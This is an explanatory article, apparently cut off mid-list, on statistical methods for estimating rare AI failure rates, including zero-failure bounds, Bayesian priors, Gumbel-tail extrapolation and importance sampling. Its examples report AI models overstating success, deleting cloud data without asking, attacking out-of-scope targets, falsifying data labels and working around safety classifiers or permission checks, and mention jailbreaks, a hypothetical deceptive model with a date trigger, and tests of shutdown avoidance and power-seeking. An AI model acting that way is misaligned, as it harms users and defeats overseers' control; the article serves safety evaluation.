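# Combining expert judgment with sparse test data to estimate rare AI failures

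## What a rare failure rate is and why testing alone cannot settle it

An AI system's failure rate is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated population of uses, produces a specified bad behavior. Developers usually estimate it before release by running the system on test cases and counting the failures. The count is enough for common failures. But a failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand, even though a widely used system may produce it every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast typical evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployment at billions of queries a day.

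It can also help to extrapolate statistically from the limited tests and to draw on expert judgment, giving more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers. Both methods require us to define the failure rate precisely and to understand how accurately we can estimate it from test results alone.

### What the number refers to

Anyone who states a failure rate has to specify which behavior counts as a failure, the population of uses, the unit of exposure (a query, a task, an hour of operation) and the model version. Changing any of these changes the rate, often by a large factor.

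A failure rate depends on which behavior counts as a failure. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with the new model, and an automated monitor graded the results for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2, which include overstated claims of success. It flagged 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or above, where the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The first rate is more than 200 times the second, although the model and tasks are the same. The rate also depends on the model version. On the same tasks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 flags at severity 3 or above.

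Which uses are counted can affect a failure rate even more. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A failure rate for "cybersecurity tasks" would therefore depend heavily on how many users write the more explicit instructions.

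Failure rates are also hard to compare when they use different units. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An agent can produce many completions per task. If a task took 50, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean lapses in as many as 0.5% of tasks, so the figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's per-task percentages. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the same problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

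Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers try to provoke the harm, score answers and sample. For example, switching to a judge that also flags borderline answers will raise the observed rate even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three measures of risk in deployment

A failure rate is an average over queries, and the same average can describe very different risks. Each query has a per-query failure probability, the chance that the model produces the bad behavior when someone samples an answer to that query. A tester can measure it by sampling many answers and counting the failures. Jones and colleagues call this quantity "elicitation probability", which is different from the elicitation of expert opinion. They found that it is small but nonzero for many queries. Even a jailbreak (a prompt written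 to get around a model's refusals) that almost always fails can occasionally produce usable instructions.

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the per-query failure probabilities of the n queries in a deployment. Jones and colleagues define three measures on them:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n values.
- Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose value exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only queries that produce the behavior fairly reliably.
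- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two invented deployments of 10,000 queries each show how the measures can differ. In deployment A, one query has a failure probability of 0.5, and each of the other 9,999 has a failure probability of 0.00001. In deployment B, every query has a failure probability of 0.0001.

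| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Behavior frequency (threshold 0.1) | 0.01% | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 0.55 | 0.63 |

A and B have similar aggregate risks, but fixing the one bad query in A would cut its aggregate risk to about 0.10, while B has no bad query to fix. Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure can reuse it or pass it on. If a single failure anywhere would be a disaster, aggregate risk matters more, and it rises quickly with the number of uses. At a failure rate of one in a million, the probability of at least one failure in a million independent uses is 0.63.

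### What a test with no failures establishes

Suppose the true failure rate is p and a tester runs n independent uses drawn from the population of interest. Each use passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

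p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It replaces two calculations that don't work when no failures are observed. Dividing failures by tests gives a rate of zero, and the usual margin of error, which is calculated from that rate, is also zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials and reliability engineering, where people have long had to make safety claims after observing no harm.

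Schoen and colleagues (2025) found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts (sampled runs or answers). Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite this result in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3/2,800, or about 0.00107. At a million comparable uses a day, a model failing at that rate would fail about 1,070 times daily. The true rate could be far lower, but 2,800 rollouts are too few to tell.

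The same arithmetic applies to zero counts from larger samples. In OpenAI's 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor raised no flag at severity 4, the level for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. That gives a limit of about 0.000055, or 55 per million tasks. For the same system card, the evaluation organization Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research project. It found no false labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which gives a limit of 0.00015. In 10,000 baseline runs, the model falsified labels 17 times, so the limit applies only to prompts with the explanation. OpenAI gives a similar caution about a zero count from another test, which included planted targets that the model was supposed to leave alone. It says the result does not establish that Astra would respect every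 boundary in real settings.

It also matters whether the rollouts are independent. If 2,800 rollouts came from 28 prompts sampled 100 times each, they would be strong evidence about those 28 prompts but much weaker evidence about new ones. For estimating the share of prompts that fail routinely, the sample size would be 28, and the upper limit would be about one in ten.

Clean tests are still useful. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to detect a harm rate of 1%, meaning that a model with that rate would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is more than enough. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

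### How the prior changes the answer

The 95% limit is a statement about the test: had the rate been above the limit, a clean result would have been unlikely. It is not a 95% probability that the rate lies below the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two notions of confidence differ radically in meaning, although people make decisions with both. A probability for the rate itself requires Bayes' rule, which has three ingredients. The prior describes belief about the rate before the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data at each possible rate. The posterior is the belief that results from combining them:

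posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

With no failures in n tests, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ. The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors, with density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, where the analyst picks a and b to match the prior belief. Multiplying by the likelihood adds n to b, so the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n).

With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the 2,800 clean rollouts give a posterior mean of 1/2,802, or about 0.00036. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another standard default, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/2,801, or about 0.00018. At a million uses a day, the expected number of failures is roughly 360 a day under the uniform prior and 180 under the Jeffreys prior, even though the data are identical and both priors are meant to express ignorance. If the test had produced 28 failures, the two means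 would have been 0.01035 and 0.01017, a gap of less than 2%.

A strong prior affects the estimate far more. Suppose an engineer has reasons to expect a rate of about one in 100,000 and expresses this as a = 1 and b = 99,999. After 2,800 clean rollouts, the mean falls only from 0.0000100 to 0.0000097, so the estimate still comes almost entirely from the engineer's opinion.

Kaur reaches a similar result by comparing two specific rates. A clean run on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.001 as at 0.0005, so someone who began with even odds between the two would then give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. Kaur also finds that a clean run on 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by even a factor of two when the higher rate is below about 0.000014.

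When tests produce no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, so it is better to obtain that prior openly from people with relevant knowledge than to accept a statistical default. Relying on experts also carries a risk. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who has to supply a complete prior distribution may add unsupported assumptions, and that these can largely determine the conclusion when there are few or no failures. Their remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief and computes the least favorable posterior confidence consistent with it.

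### Why more testing does not close the gap

A bigger test can tighten the upper limit on a failure rate, but making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million such runs. A system whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass that test only 5% of the time, so a system needs a considerably lower rate to be likely to pass.

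Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this means for software with extreme safety requirements. Civil aviation demanded fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with essentially no prior knowledge, and showed that after t₀ hours without failure the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation first, which is about 114,000 years on a single machine. A strong prior shortens the test only by assuming most of the conclusion. Someone who can test for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must more or less believe that before testing starts.

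This problem is milder for self-driving cars. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* cites a RAND Corporation calculation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than about one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. A hundred cars running continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Manufacturers would update the cars many times in that period, and each significant update may change the rate.

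AI models are much cheaper to test than cars, which extends what testing can show. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and they deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can demonstrate. They worry instead about whether the test setup and the method for deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted. The same doubt applies to a language model test with millions of rollouts and an automated grader.

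Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also gives reason to doubt that expert opinion can easily fill the gap. They found that evidence from good development methods and past projects raised confidence only modestly. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and the observer started with no view of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12, far below the assurance an airliner needs. They insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation.

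Tail extrapolation uses the pattern of the most extreme observations to estimate how often events rarer than any in the test data will occur. Jones and colleagues, for example, made such a forecast by fitting a Gumbel tail to the riskiest queries they tested. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgments about quantities that nobody can measure directly. These judgments supply the prior, and methods such as Roger Cooke's Classical Model give them a firmer basis by scoring the experts on questions with known answers.

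## Extrapolating from tested queries to the worst queries in deployment

A test too small to include the worst queries in deployment still gives some information about them. If the failure probability rises steadily from the 1-in-10 query to the 1-in-100 query to the 1-in-1,000 query, an analyst can extend the trend to rarer ones. Jones and colleagues based a forecasting procedure on this idea and checked it against much larger sets of queries. They call the procedure the Gumbel-tail method, after a standard distribution of extreme values.

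### From test queries to a forecast

The method uses each query's probability of failure instead of its pass-or-fail result. A model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with some of the requests it refused in a test and a one-in-a-thousand chance with others. Those differences show how quickly the risk grows toward the worst queries.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one query in n exceeds. Only the riskiest 0.1% of queries exceed Q(1,000), for instance. The riskiest of n queries usually has a failure probability somewhere near Q(n), so Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of worst-query risk. An analyst with m test queries takes five steps:

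1. Draw the m queries from the same population as the deployment queries, and estimate the failure probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores and give each a survival probability, which is the estimated fraction of all queries that score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their survival probabilities: log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
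5. Extend the line to a survival probability of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues do not state the rule in step 3, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that it matches the points in their plot.

The double logarithm in step 2 keeps the forecast probability between 0 and 1. A line drawn through the raw probabilities could rise above 1, but any score converts back to a valid probability. A failure probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and 0.5 has a score of 0.37.

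### The quantile formula and a worked example

Write ψ(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds. The survival probability at that score is 1/n, so the fitted line gives

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

The left side equals −log n. Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b, which does not follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum give it with +b. The error is probably only in the write-up, because forecasts made with the wrong sign would have been far too high to match the results Jones and colleagues report.

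Undoing the double logarithm gives the forecast itself:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is below 1 because a is negative.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a failure probability of 0.0001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has 0.001. Their values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 3/4. The line through the two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4, and it gives these forecasts:

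| Number of queries | −log p | Score | Failure probability of the 1-in-n query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (given) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (given) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.054 |

With the sign as printed, the forecast at 10,000 queries would be 0.98.

The same line also gives the other two measures of deployment risk. To estimate behavior frequency, the analyst finds the n at which Q(n) reaches the chosen threshold. In the example, Q(n) reaches 0.5 at about 100 billion queries, so about one query in 100 billion would produce the behavior more than half the time. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing a random percentile for each query. They take the query's failure probability from the test data if the percentile is within the tested range,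 and from the line if it is beyond that range. They then compute the chance of at least one failure.

### What extreme value theory contributes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare extremes. Averages of many independent observations tend toward a normal distribution, almost whatever the observations look like, and extremes show a similar regularity. Take only the scores above a high threshold, and let y be the amount by which a score exceeds it. As Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, explains, these excesses tend under broad conditions toward a generalized Pareto distribution:

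P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high scores are comparatively common. If ξ is negative, scores have a ceiling. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), whose logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/σ. Jones and colleagues assume this last case, known as the Gumbel case.

The theory therefore narrows the choice of curves to one family, but it doesn't show that ξ is zero for a particular model and behavior, or how far into the tail the straight line begins. For example, a normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel case, yet the logarithm of its survival probability still curves noticeably at the depths a test can reach.

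Jones and colleagues support their choice by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so the worst-query risk might follow a similar line. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

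The forecast also relies on the test queries being independent draws from the deployment population, so a change in what users ask after release can invalidate it. It relies, too, on the test happening to include the kinds of query that cause the highest scores in deployment.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, all now several generations old. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, another Claude model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful instructions. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the worst-query risk of each deployment set and compared the forecast with the actual maximum. For aggregate risk, they resampled the queries to simulate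 deployments of up to 500,000. In most experiments, a failure meant that the model produced one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute its probability exactly without sampling answers.

The log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all m scores and calculates the expected maximum of n draws from it. This is equivalent to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution, hence the name. Because the baseline fits all the scores, the hundreds of ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones. The errors below are average absolute errors in base-10 logarithms, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

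| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, harmful instructions | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful instructions (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Averaged over deployment sizes, the error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's error barely fell. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

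The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Even the exact value of Q(n) would fall below the actual maximum in about 63% of deployments, so the 34% figure indicates that the Gumbel-tail method has a clear upward bias. An upward bias is safer than a downward one, although this one was not designed as a safety margin.

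For behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 when such queries were too rare to appear in the test. The baseline did very badly because a moderate underestimate of the extreme scores becomes a huge underestimate of how often they pass a threshold. Its error rose from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38 but left the baseline's almost unchanged. About half of the Gumbel-tail error therefore came from the random selection of test queries, while the baseline's error came mostly from assuming the wrong shape for the distribution.

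A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a key term from the harmful instructions. The method's error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test as the forecast. Failure probabilities were much higher than in the main experiments, though, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale. When no tested query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

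For the forecasts of misaligned actions, a Claude model wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that developers use to set up an assistant, covering domains such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method forecast the probability of the misaligned choice under the system prompt most likely to produce it. The average error in that probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers combined each system prompt's results over ten questions, the method and the baseline did about equally well. Answers to multiple-choice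 questions may also differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should generate attack queries with a cheap model or fewer, better ones with an expensive model. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

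### What ten observations can support

The fit uses only ten points, however large the test is. With 1,000 test queries, these points range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a forecast for a million queries extends the line beyond them by three times that distance on a log scale. Small changes in the data have large effects that far out. In the worked example, if the 1-in-1,000 query had a failure probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast at a million queries would rise from 0.054 to 0.15. With 0.0005, it would fall to 0.014.

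Ten points are also too few to show whether the tail is straight. Zhou gives the standard error of an estimated shape as approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. When ξ is near zero, the 95% margin is about ±0.2 with 100 observations and roughly ±0.6 with ten. Even the smaller margin makes a large difference to the forecast. In the worked example, a curve through both given points reaches a failure probability of 0.51 at a million queries if ξ = 0.2, but only 0.008 if ξ = −0.2. Jones and colleagues fix ξ at zero, which avoids estimating it from too little data, but any error in that assumption carries over into the forecast.

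They leave uncertainty intervals to future work. Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect line, because the worst query in a deployment depends on which queries arrive. If the line in the worked example were exactly right, the highest failure probability among 100,000 queries would still fall between about 0.012 and 0.069 in 90% of deployments.

Their ground truth extends at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, since checking a billion queries would cost too much. They expect the method to stay accurate further out, noting that a deployment of billions of queries is only slightly farther away on a logarithmic plot. That is reasonable if the tail stays straight, but nobody can check whether it does over the added distance, and the overestimates in their own red-teaming experiments grew with the length of the forecast.

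### Tests and criticism from 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. They separate three sources:

- Noise in the highest scores. Its average effect with ten points is to push the forecast up. The rule in step 3 places the highest test scores at less extreme ranks than they typically have on a logarithmic scale, so the line climbs too quickly. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail would suit a deployment about 2.7 times as large. Other placement rules can remove this average bias, but not the noise.
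- Curvature of the tail. If scores grow more slowly than the line toward the extreme, the forecast is too high, and if they grow faster, it is too low.
- Kinds of query that the test misses. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

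The upward noise probably explains much of the overestimation that Jones and colleagues saw. Missing some kinds of query is the more serious problem, because a better formula cannot recover information the test does not contain. Jones and colleagues used one or two fixed instructions to generate all the queries for a topic, which may have made the queries more uniform than real traffic.

Forecasts were less accurate on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median shortfall ranged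 from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test, too large a share to count as a tail. The direction of the error also changed with the size of the test. For a closely related score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. The experiments show that the favorable error rates on generated queries may not hold for real prompts, but they don't establish that the method always underestimates risk on those prompts.

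Zhou's results indirectly support the straight line. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier rated the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1. The ceiling at 1 made the tails look very heavy, with estimated shape parameters of 0.9 to 1.2. Transforming each rating s to log(s/(1 − s)) removes the ceiling, and the estimates then fell between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel case. For two of the four models, the confidence interval lay entirely below zero, which would make a straight-line forecast somewhat too high. Zhou studied the toxicity of answers rather than per-query failure probabilities, so the finding may not transfer.

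In the same work, Zhou found that shape estimates from small samples can be unreliable. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou estimated the shape from the 100 highest ratings for one model, with and without random noise added to its inputs. The estimates were 0.69 and 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test rejected neither. With 30,000 prompts, the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models requires at least 1,570 observations above the threshold for each.

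An extension by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, addresses the first step of the procedure. Instead of the probability of one fixed sentence, they estimate the probability of any harmful answer, using a more efficient form of sampling. They then predict the chance that the worst of n new queries will exceed a threshold τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

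where F(τ) is the fraction of queries whose failure probability is at most τ. They took 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to estimate F, and found that the predictions matched the other 70% well. This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both.

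Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability. For one request to Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, the probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 0.19 in the riskiest of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss the highest failure probabilities even if it covers every topic.

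Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it to minimize the forecast error, so that its highest scores fall closer to a straight line. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The method needs a large set of scored queries for training, and they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. A model could learn to score well without becoming safer, for example by producing the bad output later in its reply, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

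Other researchers estimate rare probabilities directly instead of forecasting them by extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary, with forecasting better suited to anticipating when rare failures might appear at scale and direct estimation better suited to putting a precise probability on a particular event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) tried direct estimation on two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by steering a simulation toward prompts that cause extremely long answers. Their probabilities apply to an artificial population of prompts and do not estimate how often such answers occur in actual use.

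## Measuring failures too rare to observe directly

The Gumbel-tail method starts with the failure probability of each tested query, and many of those probabilities are too small to measure by counting failures. To estimate a probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100/p sampled answers, which is ten million when p is 0.00001. A single answer per query is a poor guide to these probabilities. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

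In 2026, several groups published methods for measuring rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Most alter the model so that it fails often, measure its failures, and correct for the alteration. One correction reweights the altered model's failures by how likely the original model was to produce them. The other measures how the failure rate falls as the altered model gets closer to the original, and extends the trend to the original model.

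This work goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which called the problem low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would lead a model to produce a chosen token. Their models always produced the most likely next token, so the randomness came from the inputs. They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, with a method that fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities. They found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both methods beat ordinary sampling.

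The models had only one to four layers, but the work was motivated by concern about catastrophic failures in much larger ones. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a trigger would almost never appear in testing but could become common later. Most of the 2026 methods instead fix the prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled answer fails.

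### Importance sampling

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a fixed prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. The tester draws n answers from the altered model and gives each failing answer the weight P(y)/Q(y). The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) × (sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the failing answers)

The altered model produces a failing answer y with probability Q(y), and the tester gives that answer a weight of P(y)/Q(y), where P(y) is the original model's probability of producing it. Each failing answer therefore contributes P(y) per sample on average. These contributions sum to the original model's failure probability, so the estimate is unbiased, provided that the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can. The tester can calculate the weights exactly because a language model assigns a probability to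 each token of any answer.

Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, and the failure takes two forms, A and B. An altered model fails 21% of the time. On average, 1,000 answers from the altered model give this result:

| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Number drawn | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 |
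| Form B | 0.00008 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 10 | 0.08 |
| No failure | 0.9999 | 0.79 | – | 790 | 0 |

The total weight is 0.1, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. By comparison, 1,000 answers from the original model would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

The error of the estimate depends on how often the altered model fails and on how evenly the alteration raises different failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two:

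(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the altered model's failure rate, and D is zero if the alteration multiplies the probability of every failing answer by the same factor. In the example, the first term is 3.8 and the second is 59, so nearly all the error comes from the uneven treatment of A and B. The relative standard error is about 25%, and direct sampling would need about 158,000 answers to match it. If the altered model had raised the probabilities of A and B by the same factor and still failed 21% of the time, the error would have been only 6%.

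Uneven amplification can be much worse than this. Suppose the altered model produced form B only once in 100,000 answers. Each B would then have a weight of 8. About 99 batches in 100 would contain no B and would give an estimate of 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. The remaining batches would give about 0.008, 80 times the true value. The average over many batches would still be correct, but an evaluator with a single batch that contained no B would see no sign of the error, because all the observed weights would be equal and the estimate would look precise.

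### Importance sampling on safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They made altered models by shifting the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A stronger shift produces more failures, but it also moves the altered model further from the original and makes the importance weights more variable. They therefore chose the settings with a pilot on 10% of the requests.

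Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and it could estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and it saved more samples when the behavior was rarer.

The direct counts limit what these comparisons can show. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018 for the failure probability, and the comparison left out requests with no failures in the direct sample. Nobody has used direct counts to check the reported probabilities that fall far below this range, including the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4 in the previous section and another of five in a trillion.

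### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Developers often have a less safe version of a model in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the two models' logits at every token:

blended logits = α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe logits)

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in α once the rate is below about 50%. A tester can therefore measure the rate at several values of α where failures are common, fit a line to the logarithms, and extend it to α = 1. If the blend fails 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

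They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. That result concerns ranking prompts by risk and does not show how close the estimated rates were to the true ones.

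Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in their test. However, they drew the importance samples from the less safe model without tuning the alteration as Angell and colleagues did, so the comparison provides little evidence about well-tuned importance sampling.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method that needs only one labeled batch. It compares a model before and after the fine-tuning that made a failure rare, and uses the change between them as the path. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the earlier model is at 0. Positive values extend the path past the earlier model, where failures become common. The method, ALE, has three steps:

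1. Amplify: construct the blended models along this path.
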